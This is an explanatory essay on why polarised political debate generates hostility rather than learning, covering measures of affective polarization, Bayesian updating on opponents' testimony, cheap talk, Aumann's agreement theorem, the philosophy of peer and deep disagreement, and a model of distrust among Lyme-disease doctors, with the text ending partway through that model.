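# Why Polarised Public Debate Becomes Unproductive, and When Disagreeing People Learn from Each Other

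## What makes a debate produce heat rather than light?

Political polarization is the division of a public into opposed camps, usually along party lines. Political scientists, psychologists, economists and philosophers all study it, and much of their work is about why discussing questions tied to group identity often leaves people angrier and no wiser. This is puzzling because people who disagree tend to hold different evidence, so talking should leave both of them better informed.

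In the US debate over election security, for example, large majorities in both parties want every eligible citizen, and nobody else, to be able to vote, but they disagree about which part of this is failing. Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy?* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which 79% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans thought that "no ineligible voters are permitted to vote" described American elections at least somewhat well. For "no eligible voters are prevented from voting", the figures were 61% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans.

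Each party is right about something the other tends to miss. Democrats have the stronger case on illegal voting. Repeated audits and academic studies have found fraud by non-citizens and through mail ballots to be exceedingly rare, according to The Star's *Trump's election fraud claims spread distrust before midterms, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* (2026). Republicans have evidence on voter ID laws, which opponents expect to keep eligible people from voting. In *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons (2021) tracked registration and turnout from 2008 to 2018 and found no drop, overall or in any group by race, gender, age or party. But average turnout can hold steady even when officials turn some people away, so a volunteer who has watched this happen at a polling place knows something the turnout figures cannot show.

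A Republican and a Democrat who shared what they knew about voter ID could both come away with a more accurate picture. But the dispute is identity-charged, meaning that people treat a position on it as a sign of group membership. Photo ID is popular on both sides, with 95% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats in favour, according to Pew figures in IVN's *The Political Reality*. The same commentary attributes the fight partly to signalling, with Republicans showing their voters that they guard against fraud and Democrats showing theirs that they protect minorities from suppression. The legal scholar Robbennolt, in *Political Polarization*, cites a survey in which 59% of Americans called talking politics with people they disagree with stressful and frustrating.

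### Heat and light

Heat means hostility between the sides, and light means more accurate beliefs or a better understanding of the other side's reasons. People can gain that understanding without their beliefs becoming more accurate. For example, a Democrat may learn why a neighbour distrusts mail ballots and still think, correctly, that fraud is rare.

A debate can become less hostile without people learning much more from each other. The contact hypothesis, the idea that interaction between groups under favourable conditions reduces prejudice between them, concerns only hostility. In *Talking Across the Aisle*, Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi (2026) paired Democrats and Republicans for video conversations about policy-relevant facts. Talking to an opponent made people warmer towards the other party, and the effect lasted at least three months. But participants found it harder to learn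 from opponents than from allies, even though opponents had more to teach them, because they did not trust their opponents' knowledge.

People can also become better informed about a divisive issue without becoming more hostile to their opponents. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem gave more than 1,000 Americans a large set of facts about gun control, some favouring each side, and paid them a modest sum to engage with the facts. People learned the unwelcome facts as well as the welcome ones and moved towards moderate positions. A month later both the knowledge and the shift remained, and hostility towards opponents had not increased, according to AlphaGalileo's *Bridging Political Debates*. Participants did not have to argue with anyone, which may partly explain the result. Hostile exchanges can be informative too, as when a barrister's aggressive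 cross-examination exposes a false alibi.

### What "polarization" refers to, and how researchers measure it

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party's supporters and towards the other party's. It can grow without people moving further apart on any issue, as Robbennolt points out. But in *Beyond Observational Relationships*, Gidron, Adams and colleagues present evidence from a ten-country experiment that policy disputes cause affective polarization.

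Belief polarization occurs when opinions on a question move further apart, or stay apart, as people receive evidence. To detect it, a researcher has to measure opinions before and after the evidence, since asking people whether they have changed is a poor substitute. In a well-known experiment on the death penalty, Charles Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents two studies with opposite conclusions, and both camps reported that they had become more extreme. Later experimenters got the same reports but found no such movement when they measured attitudes directly. If anything, the attitudes had converged slightly, according to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*.

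Sorting is the movement of people into parties according to their opinions, and it can widen the gap between parties without anyone changing their mind. Suppose two parties have 50 voters each, and half of each party supports a voter ID law. If 20 supporters then move from the second party to the first, and 20 opponents move the other way, the first party has 45 supporters out of 50 and the second has 5 out of 50. The gap has grown from zero to 80 percentage points. Researchers usually measure sorting by this kind of gap, or by the correlation between party and opinion. A wide gap can also be stable. The 42-point difference over ineligible voters that Pew Research Center found in 2026 is about the same as in 2018.

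Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. European surveys more often ask how much people like each party from 0 to 10, which *Affective polarization in Europe* treats as equivalent. A person's score is the rating they give their own party minus the rating they give the other party, so someone who rates them 80 and 30 scores 50. The country's score is the average of these individual scores.

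That score does not distinguish liking one party from disliking the other. A voter who rates the parties 80 and 50 and a voter who rates them 50 and 20 both score 30, but the first likes one party and is neutral towards the other, while the second is neutral towards one and dislikes the other. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, therefore measure each rating from the neutral point of 50, so that the first voter shows only "in-party love" and the second only "out-party hate".

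Measuring polarization is a further problem in countries with several parties, because researchers have to decide which party counts as the other side. Suppose a voter rates her own party 80 and two rivals 20 and 60, and the first rival has three times as many supporters as the second. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro weight the rivals by their support, which gives an average of 30 and a polarization score of 80 minus 30, or 50. Another common method counts only the party she likes least, which gives a score of 60. This makes it risky to compare levels of polarization across studies.

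Low ratings on a feeling thermometer show coldness towards the other party, and Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) warns against interpreting them as hatred. People asked about "the Republican Party" may well be thinking of its leaders and activists rather than their Republican neighbours.

### How far hostility has risen

In the United States, the average gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other party roughly doubled, from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, according to Boxell and colleagues. Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, find a similar rise, from 24 points in 1980 to 51 in 2020. The gap grew mainly because Americans came to dislike the other party more, not because they grew fonder of their own. The share rating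 the other party at zero rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020.

Part of this rise comes from a change in how the data were collected. Both estimates use the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that moved online in 2020, and people give harsher ratings when no interviewer is listening. Tyler and Iyengar conclude that the switch inflated the rise moderately. They also found that the survey attracts too many committed partisans, but correcting for this reduces the rise only from 30.9 points to 29.3. To test whether an hour of political questions puts people in a partisan mood, they asked 1,000 people a few questions about either politics or shopping before the thermometer. The political questions did not raise the scores. Ratings given only to interviewers show the same decline. Good Authority reports that in these interviews the average rating of the opposite party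 fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. In the 1980s the survey switched from asking about "Democrats" to asking about "the Democratic Party", which could explain part of the long drop but not the five-point fall since 2016.

Polarization has risen in some rich democracies and fallen in others. Of the twelve countries that Boxell and colleagues compared over four decades, the United States had the steepest rise, at 5.6 points per decade. Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand had smaller rises, while polarization fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. Many of these trends are estimated from only a few surveys, and Switzerland's is statistically indistinguishable from America's. From 2000 onwards, the estimated trend is upward in every country except Britain and Germany. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, using 143 elections in twelve Western democracies,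 find that most publics may be no more polarized overall than they used to be, but that dislike of other parties now accounts for more of that polarization.

Most of the experiments use American participants, which matters when applying their results elsewhere. *Moral Dimensions of Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2025), a handbook chapter that concentrates on the United States, notes that researchers have replicated many of the psychological processes in other countries, but the size of an effect can differ between countries. AlphaGalileo's *Is Political Polarization Dangerous?* describes a 2026 experiment in nine democracies in which researchers told a third of the participants that political opponents often have a lot in common, then asked them to name three similarities. Hostility fell by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, except in the United States, where the exercise had no effect.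 A remedy that fails in the United States may therefore work elsewhere, and presumably the reverse can happen too. Opponents are also easier to identify in American experiments, because the country has two main parties. A German voter faces several rival parties, some of which may be her own party's coalition partners.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

To judge whether people have learned from a conversation, it helps to have a standard for how much a given piece of evidence should change their views.

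A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule is the rule for changing a credence according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose Ruth's credence that a county has a serious problem with fraudulent mail ballots is 0.6, and Dan's is 0.2. Auditors then check a sample and find nothing wrong. Ruth and Dan agree that the probability of a clean audit is 0.9 if there is no serious problem and 0.3 if there is one. Ruth's new credence is 0.3 × 0.6 divided by (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 0.18 / 0.54, which is about 0.33. The same calculation for Dan gives 0.06 / 0.78, or about 0.08.

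They still disagree, as they should given these numbers, because they started in different places. But both moved in the same direction, and the gap between them shrank from 0.40 to about 0.26. Enough evidence of this kind would shrink it almost to nothing.

Ruth's credence should change only because the 0.9 and the 0.3 differ. If she believed that the auditors would announce a clean result whatever they found, the two numbers would be equal, and the rule would leave her credence at 0.6. To an observer, this can look the same as failing to update for a less respectable reason, such as identity-protective cognition, which is processing evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark membership of one's group.

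### Why disagreement ought to help

Opponents are useful because they have seen different things, and this is true even of professionals. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined which scientific papers American policymakers cite. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science* reports that only 6.7% of nearly 200,000 papers were cited by both Republicans and Democrats. The overlap was notably absent on climate, inequality, race and gender. Each side presumably picks the research that suits it, so neither collection is a fair sample, but together they contain more than either does alone.

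Averaging two people's guesses cancels some of the error when one guess is too high and the other too low. Suppose a state wrongly rejected 100 ballots, and one person guesses 60 and another 130. They are off by 40 and 30, but their average, 95, is off by only 5. If they had guessed 130 and 150, their average, 140, would be off by 40, which is also the average of their individual errors.

How much people gain from combining their views therefore depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Two equally good estimators might each be typically off by 20, with no tendency to guess too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 14. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both people follow the same news, the figure is about 17. If the errors are identical, it is still 20, and the second estimate adds nothing. Allies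 are more likely than opponents to share their errors. This fits Braghieri and colleagues' observation that participants had more to learn from counter-partisans (supporters of the opposing party) than from people on their own side.

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing opponents in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, and anyone who silences it assumes their own infallibility. More often, Mill thought, rival opinions each contain part of the truth, and each needs the other to supply what it leaves out. The election dispute looks rather like that. But Mill held that even when an opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it contested forget the grounds for it and eventually lose sight of what it means. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. He thought people had to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them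 and defended them in earnest, rather than from their own teachers, who present them alongside the refutations.

Mill conceded that free discussion often makes sectarian opinion worse, because partisans reject a truth all the more violently when it comes from people they regard as opponents. He thought that calmer and more disinterested bystanders benefited most.

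## When should another person's disagreement change your mind?

When Ruth and Dan learned of the clean audit, they agreed on how strong the evidence was. If Ruth's only new evidence is instead Dan's opinion, how much she should change her mind depends on how often she thinks he is right.

Say Ruth's credence that a job-training policy works is 0.8, and Dan tells her that it fails. She thinks that on questions like this he gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. So the probability of his saying "it fails" is 0.9 if the policy fails and 0.1 if it works. By Bayes' rule, her new credence that the policy works is

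0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31.

Other levels of reliability give very different answers:

| How often Ruth thinks Dan is right | Her credence after he disagrees |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.90 |

If Dan has a 50% chance of being right about whether the policy works, his opinion is as uninformative as a coin toss. If his chance is only 30%, his saying that the policy fails is evidence that it works. But to put him at 30%, you have to believe that something, such as a bad news source, is systematically misleading him, because an ignorant person who guesses will be right half the time.

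These percentages express Ruth's epistemic trust in Dan, which is how reliable she thinks he is on this question, not how much she likes him. Depending on that trust, the same statement from Dan can move her towards his view, leave her view unchanged, or move her further from his.

Distrust is often mutual. Suppose Ruth's credence that the policy works is 0.8 and Dan's is 0.2, and each tells the other whether they think it works. If each thinks the other is right 60% of the time, they move to 0.73 and 0.27, and the gap shrinks from 0.60 to about 0.45. If each thinks the other is right only 30% of the time, they move to 0.90 and 0.10, and the gap grows to about 0.81. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, so if they have made a mistake, it is in their 30% estimates of each other's reliability.

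The calculation also assumes that Dan's judgement rests on something Ruth has not already counted. If they both formed their views from the same newspaper article, his opinion should change her view less.

### Statements that carry no information

Now suppose Dan is a party spokesman, and his party's position is that the policy fails. He would say so whether or not it was true, so the probability of his statement is 1 either way. Ruth's credence should therefore stay at 0.8, just as it would after an audit that was bound to come out clean. This holds even if Ruth thinks Dan's private judgement is right 90% of the time, because his public statement doesn't depend on it.

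Usually a listener cannot tell whether a speaker is repeating the party line. If Ruth thinks Dan is equally likely to be doing so or reporting his private judgement, the probability that he says "it fails" is 0.95 if the policy fails and 0.55 if it works. Her credence then drops only to 0.70, rather than to the 0.31 it would reach if she were sure he was reporting his private judgement. But if Dan broke with his party and said that the policy works, she could rule out the party line, and her credence would rise to 0.97. This is why a Republican who calls fraud through mail ballots rare, or a Democrat who says that voter ID laws leave turnout unchanged, can be more informative than someone who agrees with their party.

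A speaker with a stake in what the audience believes creates a similar problem. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no effort or money to make and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models an informed speaker and a listener who acts on what the speaker says. In the model, a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can convey only roughly what they know, and talk can be more informative when the two want similar things.

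Wolitzky (2024) sets out a simple version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. As a numerical example, suppose an official knows how well a policy works on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely beforehand. The official wants the public to believe a score 10 points above the true one. If the public took precise claims at face value, an official who knew that the score was 50 would announce 60. The public would expect this and subtract 10, so the official would announce 70, and so on, until precise claims were no longer credible.

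A biased official can still make rough claims that the public can believe. Suppose the official says only "low" for scores below 30 or "high" for scores above 30, and the public responds by estimating 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true score is 20 and the official's bias is 10 points, the official wants the public to believe 30. The estimate of 15 is closer to 30 than the estimate of 65 is, so the official truthfully says "low". With a bias of 5 points, the official could credibly use three grades instead of two. With a bias of 25 points or more, the public could learn nothing from the official's claims.

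Wolitzky also points out that any such situation has what game theorists call a "babbling equilibrium", an outcome in which talk conveys nothing. Listeners who expect no information ignore what they hear, and an ignored speaker has no reason to be accurate. So distrust can sustain itself even when the two sides' interests would allow them to exchange some information.

Conflicting interests seldom rule out informative talk. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants to sell either one. The buyer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about that. Similarly, a party's policy expert who wants voters to back either of the party's two crime bills could be a good guide to which is stronger. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, prove that long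 conversations can achieve more than a single message. A speaker can also offer evidence that the listener can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Dan the spokesman could give Ruth the evaluation of the policy, and she could then read it and ignore his opinion, though she should still wonder which evaluations he withheld.

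### Can honest people agree to disagree?

Suppose Ruth and Dan are both honest and both want the truth. A theorem implies that, under certain conditions, they cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Priors are the credences people have before they get any evidence, and posteriors are the credences they have afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

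*Agreeing to disagree politically* illustrates the idea with two players who privately toss the same coin ten times each and then announce their estimates. Suppose they both know that the coin favours either heads or tails by 70 to 30, and they start with a credence of 0.5 in each. Ruth gets seven heads and three tails, so her credence that the coin favours heads rises to 0.97. Dan gets four heads and six tails, so his falls to 0.16. When they announce these numbers, each can work out how many heads the other got without being told. Together they have eleven heads and nine tails, so both move to a credence of 0.84. This is well above the average of their two announcements, about 0.56, because Ruth's tosses were stronger evidence than Dan's.

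Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the general proof with John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose it is common knowledge between them that John thinks the car is X years old and Mary thinks it is Y years old. In every possible situation that fits this common knowledge, John has some good reason for estimating X, although the reason varies. So if he knew only that he was in one of these situations, he would still estimate X. By the same reasoning, Mary would still estimate Y. But they would then have the same information, and because they have the same priors, they would have to give the same estimate, so X equals Y.

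The theorem also implies, strangely, that people with common priors cannot publicly predict the direction in which others will disagree with them (Hanson, 2002, *Disagreement is unpredictable*). In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the example of Bob, who thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice, who tells him that she puts it at 90%. Most people in Alice's position would hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. If they met the theorem's conditions, she should expect him to move to about 90%. He might go to 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she could not predict whether he would end up above or below her own estimate. In ordinary political arguments, by contrast, both sides can predict very well which way the other will disagree next.

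Agreement need not take a long conversation, as Aaronson proved after first suspecting otherwise. For their probability estimates to come within ε of each other with high probability, two people with a common prior need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits of information. Halving the gap they are willing to tolerate roughly quadruples this bound, but the bound does not depend on how much they know. The calculations are harder than the conversation. Aaronson showed that people with limited computing power could imitate the ideal conversation, but the procedure takes far too long to be practical. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) finds that people who reveal only which action they favour, rather than a probability, can also reach approximate agreement after a limited number of rounds.

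But people can agree on an inaccurate estimate, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate people agree on is approximately correct. Suppose Ruth and Dan each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that they do, so when they compare opinions they find that they already agree and have nothing more to discuss. If they had told each other how their coins landed, they would know the answer. People who share only their conclusions can miss what they would have learned by sharing their evidence.

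### Which assumptions fail in politics

Of the theorem's conditions, common knowledge of opinions is probably the one whose failure explains the least political disagreement. Party positions on guns or voter ID are about as public as opinions get. Cowen and Hanson also point out that when people are slightly unsure of each other's honesty or meaning, the theorem still allows only small disagreements.

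In politics, however, the doubt is often large. Each side suspects the other of repeating a party line or of being unable to reason about the subject. Braghieri and colleagues' participants doubted their opponents' knowledge even in friendly conversation. This suspicion is enough to prevent agreement even when it is mistaken. Ruth and Dan could both be honest and rational, but if Ruth does not know that Dan is, she has no reason to treat his number as a summary of good evidence.

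The assumption of common priors is the most controversial. Cowen and Hanson argue that relaxing most of the other assumptions would not account for ordinary disagreement, so different priors must be most of the explanation. They suggest that people have priors that favour themselves, so each person starts out believing that they reason better than others. This belief, combined with random influences such as mood or how they first heard about an issue, can generate endless disputes. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague.

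Cowen and Hanson also call disagreement dishonest when it depends on self-favouring beliefs. People complain about such beliefs in others, as when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator picks his own son for a prize. If their own disagreements depend on such beliefs, they are breaking a standard they apply to everyone else, although Cowen and Hanson think self-deception usually hides this from them. This moral charge depends on an accurate account of people's standards, and someone who objects to a biased judge has not obviously agreed that two strangers should begin life with identical priors.

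Aaronson doubts that a single common prior is a useful idealization for understanding why people disagree. He says five-year-olds at Sunday school are partly acquiring their priors there, rather than updating a shared prior over all possible religions. But he does not conclude that all priors are equally rational, since almost any belief could then be justified by some prior.

Cowen and Hanson's best reply concerns where priors come from. Someone who would hold the opposite opinion if they had grown up in a different family should ask why their own upbringing is the better guide. Sometimes there is a reason, since one family may have had better information. If there is none, they should be less confident, at least on questions of fact. Aaronson answers that understanding what one would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior. That seems true of people,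 but it gives them no reason to trust the prior they happen to have.

Political opponents also trust different sources, which has much the same effect as having different priors. If Ruth trusts the state's auditors and Dan trusts a radio host who calls them corrupt, a new audit will sway only Ruth.

### How much weight does an equal deserve?

Philosophers have approached this question by considering people who seem to be "epistemic peers", meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who often split restaurant bills in their heads. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right about half the time. Tonight one gets $43 a head and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should become much less confident in that answer, and should probably consider the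 two answers about equally likely.

According to the "equal weight view", this is how people should respond to peers in general. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends it with an argument about a horse race. Suppose Ruth and Dan are equally good at judging close finishes. Ruth thinks horse A won, and Dan thinks horse B did. If it is reasonable for Ruth to be 70% confident that she is right, it is reasonable in their next disagreement too. After 100 disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right about 70 times and Dan about 30 times. She would then have strong evidence that she was the better judge, without checking who won any of the races. Elga finds this absurd, and concludes that she should have been only 50% confident from the start.

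The equal weight view fits the calculation at the start of this section. Suppose Ruth began with no idea whether the policy worked, and her credence of 0.8 came entirely from her own judgement, which is right 80% of the time. If someone who is also right 80% of the time disagrees with her, the two judgements cancel out and her credence returns to 0.5.

Thomas Kelly has argued against the equal weight view in several papers. According to Elga, Kelly held in the first that the right response to disagreement typically depends on who has assessed the evidence correctly. In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, Kelly (2010) objects that the equal weight view makes it too easy for irrational beliefs to become reasonable. Suppose the evidence in a trial supports a credence of 0.2 that the defendant is guilty. One juror reads it correctly and arrives at 0.2, while another misreads it and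 arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, and both are now reasonable on the equal weight view. But the evidence still points to innocence, and it seems to have no bearing on what they should now believe. On Kelly's alternative, the "total evidence view", the jurors should consider both the original evidence and their disagreement about it.

*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* concedes part of this, defending equal weight fully for a person whose own credence was correct to begin with, but only tentatively for a person whose credence was not. Weatherson also raises the problem that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself. Its supporters have able colleagues who reject it, so by their own rule they should presumably be less sure of it.

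Kelly and Christensen also disagree about whether the same evidence can support more than one credence. Kelly thinks it can. If 0.7 and a slightly lower credence are both reasonable responses to the evidence, two people who hold them and recognise that both are reasonable have no obvious reason to change. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who share a patient. One is 65% confident in theory A, which calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 65% confident in theory B. The first doctor cannot comfortably give the treatment while saying that her colleague's view is just as well supported as her own. This reply is strong when the credences are far apart and something depends on the answer. It is less convincing when the difference is small, such as between 0.70 and 0.68.

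Kelly seems right that the original evidence should still count. But Elga's view is easier to follow, because each juror believes they read the evidence correctly, and advice to trust your reading if it is correct doesn't help you find out whether it is. Jurors who can go back to the evidence together should do that before they settle on a view midway between theirs.

### Opponents who disagree about everything

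Elga argues that the equal weight view does not require people to give up most of their political convictions, even though intelligent and well-informed people reject nearly all of them. His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. To decide how much weight Beth's opinion deserves, Ann has to set aside her own reasoning about abortion and ask who would probably be right if they disagreed. But she also knows Beth's views on whether humans have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and she thinks most of them are wrong. So she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and does not regard her as a peer on the question.

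Elga accepts that if Beth has been wrong often enough, her disagreement should make Ann more confident (the 30% row of the table). If Beth reasons about Ann in the same way, their views will move further apart.

One objection is that this licenses dogmatism, because it allows people to defer only to those who already agree with them. Elga replies that Ann should still listen to Beth's arguments with an open mind, and that he is discussing only how much weight Ann should give to the bare fact that Beth disagrees. He adds that friends rarely agree about everything, so people will often have to give real weight to the opinion of someone who differs from them a little. He thinks people should defer to others far more than most do.

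A harder objection is that Ann is judging Beth's answers by her own, and should instead treat the whole set of issues as one large disagreement and set aside her views on all of them. Elga responds that this would leave Ann with too little to judge Beth by. Ann's views about what makes someone good at ethics are among those she would set aside, so she would have no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is.

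That may be correct, but if Ann has no neutral opinion about Beth's reliability, she also has no neutral reason to think Beth less reliable than herself. Her low rating of Beth looks a lot like Ruth's imaginary record at the racecourse, which counted every disagreement as the other person's mistake. Elga can say that Ruth had independent grounds for thinking Dan her equal, whereas Ann never had such grounds for Beth. So Ann doesn't have to split the difference with Beth, but it doesn't follow that she is entitled to become more confident whenever Beth disagrees.

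The defence is also weaker for many political questions than it is for abortion. Whether voter ID laws reduce turnout has little to do with whether humans have souls. Ann can ask how well Beth has predicted turnout, and if Beth has done well, their disagreement about abortion should hardly matter. Political parties bundle issues that have no logical connection, and this should make Ann suspicious of her own record as well. If she took ten opinions from the same party, one unreliable source could have misled her about all ten, so she cannot count them as ten separate times that she was right and Beth was wrong.

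Opponents often find each other's positions absurd as well as mistaken. Elga accepts that this can be a reason to favour your own view. If a friend says that each person's share of a modest dinner is $280, you can reasonably think the friend has made a mistake, because answers that seem crazy are usually wrong. But if the friend finds your answer just as crazy, and each of you has been wrong about half the time in past cases like this, the two answers again deserve equal weight. In politics, each side usually finds the other's position absurd, and people seldom keep a record of who turned out to be wrong.

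### When there is no shared standard

Sometimes people who disagree have no agreed way to find out who is right. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) starts with arguments in which they do. If two baseball fans disagree about whether Rod Carew hit more triples than George Brett last year, they can look it up. Fogelin calls an argument normal when the people in it share many beliefs and preferences, and also share procedures for settling their differences.

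A deep disagreement, by contrast, comes from a clash between "framework propositions", the background commitments that determine what counts as a reason. It need not be heated, and a dispute that never ends because one person is stubborn is not deep. In Fogelin's example, two people can agree on when a foetus develops a heartbeat and brain waves, and that human life is sacred, but still disagree about abortion because they differ on whether the foetus has the moral status of a person. In his other example, racial quotas, one side assumes that only individuals can have moral claims, while the other thinks that one group can have a claim against another. Historical and statistical evidence does not settle which is right. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such disagreements, which leaves only persuasion.

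Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, notes that Fogelin may mean either that framework propositions are by nature beyond argument or only that the two parties happen to lack common ground. The first reading is much harder to defend, and the philosopher Richard Feldman rejects it. People do give reasons for and against the idea that groups have moral claims, for instance by asking whether a country can owe a debt after everyone who incurred it has died. On the second reading, the parties might find common ground later. *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement* describes cases in which "rational persuasion" resolves deep disagreements, although argument plays a different role in them than in normal disputes.

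Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks the more practical question of how the parties could tell that their disagreement is deep. A long argument that gets nowhere looks much the same whether they lack a shared standard or one of them is just stubborn. Often the only way to find out is to keep arguing, and people who give up early because the other side "lives in a different world" may be abandoning a dispute that a record book could have settled.

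Many political disputes combine questions of fact with questions of value. Suppose Ruth and Dan both accept that a voter ID law would stop 20 illegal ballots and turn away 100 eligible voters. Dan thinks an illegal ballot is ten times as bad as a lost legal one, so for him the law prevents 200 units of harm and causes 100. Ruth thinks they are equally bad, so for her it prevents 20 and causes 100. More evidence about the law's effects will not settle their disagreement unless it changes the numbers a great deal. They can still learn why they weigh the ballots differently, and Ruth might find Dan's reason persuasive. Cowen and Hanson argue that Aumann's theorem could even apply to a dispute like this if Ruth and Dan both believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. But they would also need common priors about morality, which is a demanding assumption.

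Conflicts of interest are a different kind of disagreement. Two party officials might agree about what the law would do, and privately agree about whether it is fair, but still oppose each other because it would help one party win. Neither has made a mistake that the other could correct. They need to bargain, for example by trading ID requirements for free ID cards and longer polling hours. They may have to do so without believing much of what the other says, since the official whose party gains from the law has good reason to exaggerate the fraud it would prevent, and the other has good reason to exaggerate the number of voters it would turn away.

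## How can distrust divide people who share the same evidence?

People with conflicting interests have good reason to doubt each other's claims, but distrust can also grow among people who want the same thing, report honestly and see the same evidence. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) present a mathematical model of how this can happen, which they introduce with a dispute among doctors about Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks.

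The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified Lyme disease in the mid-1970s, and doctors soon learned to treat it with antibiotics. In the early 1990s Steere began to worry that doctors were overdiagnosing it and giving harmful courses of antibiotics to people who did not need them. Patients sent him death threats. Most physicians agree with Steere that "chronic Lyme" is a mixture of damage left by past infection and other conditions, such as chronic fatigue syndrome, and they cite controlled trials in which long courses of antibiotics did not help. A minority of "Lyme-literate" physicians believe the infection persists, and cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intense treatment.

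Both groups want to relieve their patients' suffering, treat similar patients and read the same articles. But mainstream doctors tend to regard Lyme-literate doctors as quacks, and Lyme-literate doctors suspect that industry money has biased mainstream research, so each side discounts the other's evidence. The dispute has since reached national politics. In May 2026 the US health department announced a plan to combat Lyme disease (HHS, 2026). In *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than Science*, Cara (2026) welcomes the plan's extra research funding but says that other parts rest on the Lyme-literate doctors' minority view. In CIDRAP's *The wrong cure*, the physician Jake Scott writes that the patients who come to him with a diagnosis of chronic Lyme have usually been misdiagnosed.

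### A model of distrust

O'Connor and Weatherall simulate a group of people, or "agents", who choose between two actions, A and B. For example, A could be a standard treatment and B a new one. The agents all know that A succeeds half the time. B is in fact better, but the agents know only that it is either somewhat better or somewhat worse than A.

Each agent starts with a random credence that B is the better action. In every round, agents who favour B try it a fixed number of times, and the rest use A. Everyone then sees all the results and updates their credence. Only the trials of B are informative, because everyone already knows how often A works.

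If the agents trust each other completely, they always end up agreeing. Usually the results convince everyone that B is better. Sometimes a run of unlucky results pushes every agent's credence that B is better below 0.5, and then nobody tries B again, so nobody discovers the mistake.

O'Connor and Weatherall then add distrust. Their agents are certain of their own results but doubt other people's, and the doubt grows with the distance between their credences. To update on uncertain evidence, they use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose Ian tells Jill that he observed some evidence E. Her new credence in the hypothesis H, that B is better, is

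P_f(H) = P_i(H given E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H given not-E) × P_f(not-E)

where P_i is a credence before Ian's report and P_f is a credence after it. Jill works out what she would believe if E happened and what she would believe if it didn't, and weights the two by how likely she now thinks each is. If she is certain of E, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule.

Her confidence in E depends on d, the distance between her credence and Ian's, and on m, which sets how quickly distrust grows with distance:

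P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P_i(E))

If d is 0, Jill is certain that Ian's report is true. If d × m is 1 or more, P_f(E) equals P_i(E), so she ignores his report and her confidence in E stays the same.

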